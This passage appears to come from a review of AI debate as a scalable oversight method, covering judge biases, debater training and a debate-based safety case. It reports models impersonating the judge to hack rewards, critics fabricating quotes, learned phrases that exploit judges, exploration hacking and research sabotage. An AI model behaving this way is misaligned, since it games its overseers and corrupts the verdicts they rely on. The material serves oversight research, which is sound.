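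Later speeches added little. In the three pairings that benefited, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of full debates 94% to 99% of the time. Once a judge had seen a good objection and checked it, rebuttals rarely changed its verdict. These debaters had no special training in debate, and rebuttals could matter more with debaters who have it.

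### Results by task, and debaters who choose their side

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* covers a wider range of tasks. The team at Google DeepMind took 128 questions from each of nine sets and had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate them before judges that were equally strong or weaker. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge. Five sets covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge without hidden text, and one combined text with images.

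Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat because half of the consultants had to argue for the wrong answer. A judge who answers without help is a harder comparison. On tasks with a hidden article, debate beat a judge who hadn't read the article but not one who had. On the other tasks, debate had a small advantage or none over an unaided judge, even when the judge was moderately weaker than the debaters.

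The researchers suggest that the models' training may explain some of this. Developers mostly train and test models on direct questions, so reading two opposing arguments and picking a winner may be an unfamiliar task. Training judges on debates could help. People might also judge the same debates differently.

The team also let the stronger model choose its side. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. Judges were about equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong, so when the consultant was wrong, the judge usually was too. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer the model would have chosen, and an opponent argues for the other. Judges rejected the model's wrong choices much more often than in open consultancy, but accepted its right ones slightly less often.

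Whether adding an opponent helps depends on how often the model chooses the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges accept 90% of a consultant's choices, right or wrong. With an opponent, they accept 85% of the right choices and 60% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, the opponent raises the judges' accuracy from 74% to 76%. If it is right 95% of the time, the opponent lowers their accuracy from 86% to about 83%. As models improve, an assigned opponent more often has to argue against the right answer.

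This problem arises because someone has to argue against the model even when it is right. Elasky's critic didn't have to, which may be why it seldom made judges reject correct solutions. But if a supervisor allows the critic to agree, both models may make the same mistake. When the critics in those experiments erred, they usually endorsed a wrong solution.

### Order, length and confidence

As in London, the order in which some model judges read the arguments can change their verdict. Carro and colleagues measured a very large effect in small models with no instructions about what to believe:

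| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after, true side first | Right after, true side second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 83.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 67.7% | 27.3% |

Llama judged more accurately than it had before the debate when the true side came first, and less accurately than chance when it came second. Only the order of the arguments changed, so in at least 41% of the debates Llama's verdict was right in one order and wrong in the other. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy fell to 62.8%. Most of that fall therefore came from the order of the arguments, so the false side could win without a better case.

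Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect in the same experiment, and the Google DeepMind team found that using both orders made little difference to its results. The bias can also favour the second speaker, as Carro and colleagues found in an earlier study in which that debater could read the first one's speech before replying.

The usual precaution, in London and since, is to present every debate in both orders. This gives each side the same advantage overall, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts. If a supervisor accepted only the verdicts that stay the same in both orders, at least 41% of the debates judged by Llama would have no verdict.

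*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which Elasky and colleagues cite, found that model judges also tend to prefer longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. Debate experiments partly avoid both problems. The word limits in London and in the 2026 experiment meant that neither side could win by writing much more. When both debaters are copies of the same model, a preference for that model's writing shouldn't favour either of them.

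Neither precaution limits how confident a debater can sound. Both sides can sound confident, but this probably helps the false side more, because the true side could otherwise rely on better evidence. A word limit may increase this advantage if it leaves too little room to explain why a confident claim is wrong.

The judge's own confidence is easier to measure, but a model's can be badly misleading. In the 2026 experiment, 61.3% of people's verdicts after a debate were right, rising to 74.0% for verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75. But Gemma reported an average confidence above 93 in every condition, even where most of its answers were wrong.

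Confidence was an even worse guide to correctness in models whose instructions gave them a false position. The researchers calculated the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carried more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative. It was between 0.83 and 0.89 for judges on panels who had the true position, but between 0.10 and 0.37 for those with the false position, who were therefore usually more confident when they were wrong. A supervisor who accepted only the most confident verdicts from judges with the false position would discard many of the right answers they had held on to.

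## Whether more skilled or trained debaters let fewer false answers win

Based on their error tags, Michael and colleagues expect debate to become more accurate as debaters improve, and consultancy to become less accurate as consultants improve. They reason that a more skilled honest debater would leave out less of the important evidence, while a more skilled dishonest consultant would be better at hiding it.

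Their comparison of people with GPT-4, the weaker debater, fits this expectation. Judges were right more often in human debates than in GPT-4 debates, but less often in human consultancies than in GPT-4 consultancies.

But skill would also help the dishonest debater, and the tags don't record that debater's missed chances. If the honest debater had used evidence better and won all 11 debates in which they used it poorly, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 92%. If a more skilled opponent had also won 11 of the 130 debates that the honest debater won, about one in twelve, the gain would have disappeared.

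### A dispute over the New York result

A commenter on an online forum argued that the New York paper presents a negative result as a promising one. The researchers compared four settings (people and GPT-4, each in debate and consultancy), and only the difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant, at p = 0.04. The commenter didn't know whether the researchers had adjusted this figure for the number of comparisons, and they had not. Four settings make six possible pairs, so the simplest correction would multiply the p-value by six, to 0.24.

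One of the paper's authors replied that this was the team's main comparison and that they had expected a clear difference in advance. If so, no correction is needed. The author added that each human debate took about two person-hours, which kept the sample small, and that the debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to a story that takes half an hour to read. Debate should help more when the gap in expertise is wider.

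The author also attributed most of the remaining errors to silly mistakes by judges and debaters. A second author guessed that more careful judges could raise accuracy to at least 90%. These two authors were the judges who got all 36 of their debates right.

The replies deal with the statistical complaint but not with the objection that skill also helps the dishonest side.

### The advantage of arguing for the true answer

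What matters is how much each side gains from the same increase in skill. Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings. They rated each debater separately for its defence of correct answers ($E_C$) and of incorrect ones ($E_I$). When two copies of the same model debate, these ratings imply that

$$P(\text{false answer wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_C-E_I)/400}}.$$

| Gap between the ratings, $E_C-E_I$ | Debates that the false answer wins |
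|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 300 | 15% |
| 400 | 9% |

If practice adds 200 points both to the debaters' rating for arguing the true answer and to their rating for arguing the false one, they become much more persuasive, but the false answer wins as often as before. If it adds 200 points to the rating for the true answer and 100 to the rating for the false one, a 100-point gap grows to 200, and the share of debates the false answer wins falls from 36% to 24%.

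The formula also converts accuracy into a gap. London's model judges were right 76% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 200 points, and the human judges were right 88% of the time, which corresponds to about 345. Every further 120 points halves the odds of a false win, so 99% accuracy would require a gap of about 800.

In the London tournament, each of the 20 debaters played four matches against other debaters, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters argued both sides of each question, so nobody gained from being assigned easier answers. They were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. The team then had copies of the same model debate each other on different questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, and this held for several model judges.

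This result is encouraging because researchers can calculate the overall rating without knowing which answers are true. A developer could therefore get more accurate verdicts by training debaters simply to win.

In consultancy, greater persuasiveness had the opposite effect. When the team selected the best of more candidate arguments, consultants defending false answers gained more than those defending true ones, and accuracy fell. Extra persuasiveness therefore seems to favour the truth only when there is an opponent.

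The trend may not be due to persuasiveness alone. The best predictor of a debater's rating was the language model it used, and stronger models probably also understand the stories better. Better understanding helps an honest debater find the decisive line, but it can't give a dishonest debater evidence that the story doesn't contain. The rating gap is also an average over questions with verified quotes, so it could shrink where there is no text to quote. Skill also may not help an honest debater find the error in an obfuscated argument.

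### Training debaters to win

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by choosing among each debater's arguments, without changing the models. Other researchers have trained the models to win debates.

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt to train debaters and a judge, all versions of Anthropic's model Claude 2. The judge had to answer QuALITY questions without seeing the story. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, because earlier models at Anthropic had often failed to engage with their opponents. The judge learned to predict the answers marked correct while the debaters learned to persuade it.

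On 500 questions that the models hadn't trained on, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, which saw only the questions and answers, stayed at about 67%. The debaters also became more persuasive, but this doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because stronger debaters didn't strongly affect a given judge's accuracy. The London trend didn't appear here, perhaps because the models weren't capable enough. Accuracy also fell sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other, although the trained judge did better than the untrained one.

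One of the published transcripts shows that an honest debater can still have trouble presenting evidence after training. The question is where a character called Dan takes Blote, who is looking for a time machine, and the answer marked correct is a prison. The honest debater quotes Dan's remark that this is where "they do time", but the software labels the quote unverified, which can happen even with a harmless copying mistake. The judge has instructions not to trust unverified quotes. The dishonest debater has three verified quotes about a supposed time machine factory.

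Arnesen and colleagues let their debaters reply to each other. They first trained a small Llama 3 model on speeches from the New York and London debates, then had it debate itself. For each side of a question, they compared two possible speeches, $y_0$ and $y_1$. The reward $r$ for a speech was the confidence they expected the judge to have in that side at the end of the debate. Training then pushed the model to prefer $y_0$ with probability

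$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\,(r(y_0)-r(y_1))}},$$

where $\gamma$ controls how much a difference in reward matters. If $\gamma$ were 10, a speech that leaves the judge at 70% would be preferable to one that leaves the judge at 50% with a probability of 88%. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is true.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts. Without this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. Training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants to win brought no such improvement, even when the judge could read consultants' arguments for both answers side by side. But the trained debaters won more often while still using quotes that didn't support their claims.

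### Training with a critic in 2026

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, used much more capable models. A Google DeepMind team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in favour, and Bob's was the share against.

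Alice can choose any answer, so a false win in this game is either a wrong solution that the judge accepts or a correct one that it rejects. The team compared this training with two alternatives: one used the same judge but no Bob, and the other rewarded Alice according to the true answers.

| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
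| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers, and made a bigger difference later in training. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained these comments, and by 60% of the way through, almost all did. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

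This is reward hacking, where a model earns more reward by exploiting mistakes in how it is scored. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy remained close to its peak. That stability is valuable when there is no answer key, because a developer then can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

But Bob didn't learn to be a fair critic. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It sometimes quibbled about the wording of a problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length. Alice solved nearly two thirds of the problems even before training, so most of those wins must have been against correct solutions. The team stopped this by limiting critiques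 to between 50 and 150 words, but a short limit can also keep Bob from explaining a subtle error. The researchers think that models trained through debate will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

The team also tested a weaker judge that couldn't reason before answering and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. With this judge, Bob made up quotes and errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting Alice reply raised this judge's accuracy almost to the normal judge's accuracy without a reply. A reply didn't help the normal judge, and Elasky and colleagues also found that replies didn't help in debates without training.

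In another test, the team used the answer key to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict. Bob improved only slowly, even though it could learn to recognise correct solutions when it gave the verdict itself. An honest debater may therefore be able to recognise the right answer but still have difficulty learning to persuade the judge.

It isn't clear how important it is to train the critic. In the team's early experiments, critics that didn't learn were no better than no critic. But the paper also cites work in which adding a critic improved accuracy, while optimising that critic added little more. In another project it discusses, solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with baseless objections.

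### What a false win teaches the debater

In an experiment, a false win lowers the accuracy figure. In training, it also affects how the model argues in later debates. Under the reward rule in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the winning argument earns the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the losing argument loses the same amount. For a judge who gives the false answer a probability of 88%, that difference is

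$$\ln\frac{0.88}{0.12}\approx 2.$$

The dishonest argument then earns 2 points and the honest one loses 2, so the model becomes more likely to write arguments like the first and less likely to write ones like the second.

Occasional random mistakes by the judge are less of a problem. Suppose the judge picks the wrong answer in a share $e$ of debates, whatever the debaters write. A debater who can choose which answer to defend wins with probability $1-e$ by defending the true one and $e$ by defending the false one, so the true answer has an advantage of $1-2e$. Even if $e$ is 16%, that is 68 percentage points, so training still favours the truth.

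A judge's mistake is more dangerous if it is repeatable, because a debater can learn to cause it. Suppose a certain phrase raises the false answer's win rate from 15% to 90%. If dishonest debaters use the phrase in only 1% of debates, the false answer wins 15.75% of debates overall, and the phrase would be hard to notice. But each win with the phrase makes the model more likely to use it again. If the model eventually uses it in every debate, the false answer wins 90% of the time. A judge's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to its error rate afterwards.

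Anthropic's debaters learned a phrase of this kind in early experiments. When defending the false answer, they began by conceding that the other answer seemed right at first glance. The judge favored this opening, and the debaters used it constantly. Training the judge as well fixed the problem, but it required questions with known answers.

Alice's impersonation of the judge spread in the same way. Collecting eight votes evens out random variation in the judge's verdicts, but it can't correct a weakness that affects all eight. A debater can likewise learn to appeal to any false intuition that many human judges share, but can't learn anything from random mistakes, such as when a few London judges selected the wrong answer by accident.

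### Whether the early results apply to current models

Current models may be much more persuasive than the debaters in New York and London. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a debater, then rated their agreement again. The models changed people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

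Most of the debaters later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching didn't make them significantly more persuasive. But when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

The limits also reduced the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive a group was. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in people's views. People could also barely tell which partners were making things up (r = 0.05 between the share of inaccurate claims and the impression that the partner had lied).

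These conversations were more like consultancies than debates, because nobody challenged the persuader. Their results fit the London finding that accuracy falls as consultants become more persuasive, but they can't show what would happen if an equally capable opponent replied. The conversations were also about political questions, which often have no correct answer.

Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that the truth's advantage will keep growing. If people can't tell true claims from false ones on their own, the advantage has to come from what debate adds, such as verified quotes and an opponent who exposes false claims. Word limits should help by keeping either side from making dozens of claims, but the opponent still needs enough space to answer the important ones. The London tournament showed that this can work with the models of early 2024 in debates about short stories,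 but it is a much weaker guide to how current models would perform on questions where neither side can quote a decisive passage.

### How much error a deployment can tolerate

Debate can be useful even if some false answers still win. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The work comes mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the sketch, the system works in a datacentre with no outside connection, and the main danger is that it sabotages research, for example by reporting false results.

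The case depends on four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible strategies.
- Debaters with those strategies give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, $\varepsilon'$.
- Continued training during use keeps the share of wrong answers below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
- The system can't cause unacceptable harm if its error rate stays below $\varepsilon$.

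The error rate $\varepsilon$ differs from the 12% or 16% of debates that human judges got wrong in London and New York, because someone in those experiments always had to defend the answer marked incorrect. A system that chooses its own answers could nearly always be right even if its judges sometimes made random mistakes. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training. They worry more about systematic errors, which might come from judges' biases or emotions, and they don't know how low the rate of such errors would have to be. One of their suggestions is to let debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge.

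The first claim is also hard to establish. A model might deliberately avoid trying certain good arguments so that training never reinforces them. The researchers call this exploration hacking and don't yet know how to rule it out. More capable debaters therefore wouldn't necessarily argue better for the truth, because they could hold back arguments they were able to make. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their safety case is not strong with current techniques.

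*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas much of the work on AI focuses on justifying a finished system. The debate sketch partly addresses this criticism by including continued training and checks while the system is in use.

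One of these checks applies to the system's finished research papers. Another version of the model debates whether a paper is sound, and the company uses the paper only if it passes several such debates. If a false paper had a 12% chance of passing each debate, and the results were independent, its chance of passing three would be about 0.2%. But if it passed because of a weakness that every judge shared, repeating the debate would give little protection. The check could also reject many sound papers. If each had an 88% chance of passing a debate, about a third would fail at least one of three.

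To decide how much error is acceptable, Buhl and colleagues ask how many bad actions, $Z$, it would take for the system to cause unacceptable harm. They pessimistically assume that every error is as harmful as possible. For example, a system might perform 1,000 actions before the company resets it, and need five bad ones to sabotage a project. If errors are independent, the chance of at least five is about 97% at an error rate of 1%, and about 0.4% at a rate of 0.1%.

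The researchers limit the sketch to low-stakes uses, in which a few errors can't cause serious harm. If one error were enough to cause unacceptable harm, even a 0.1% error rate would give the system a 63% chance of causing it within those 1,000 actions.
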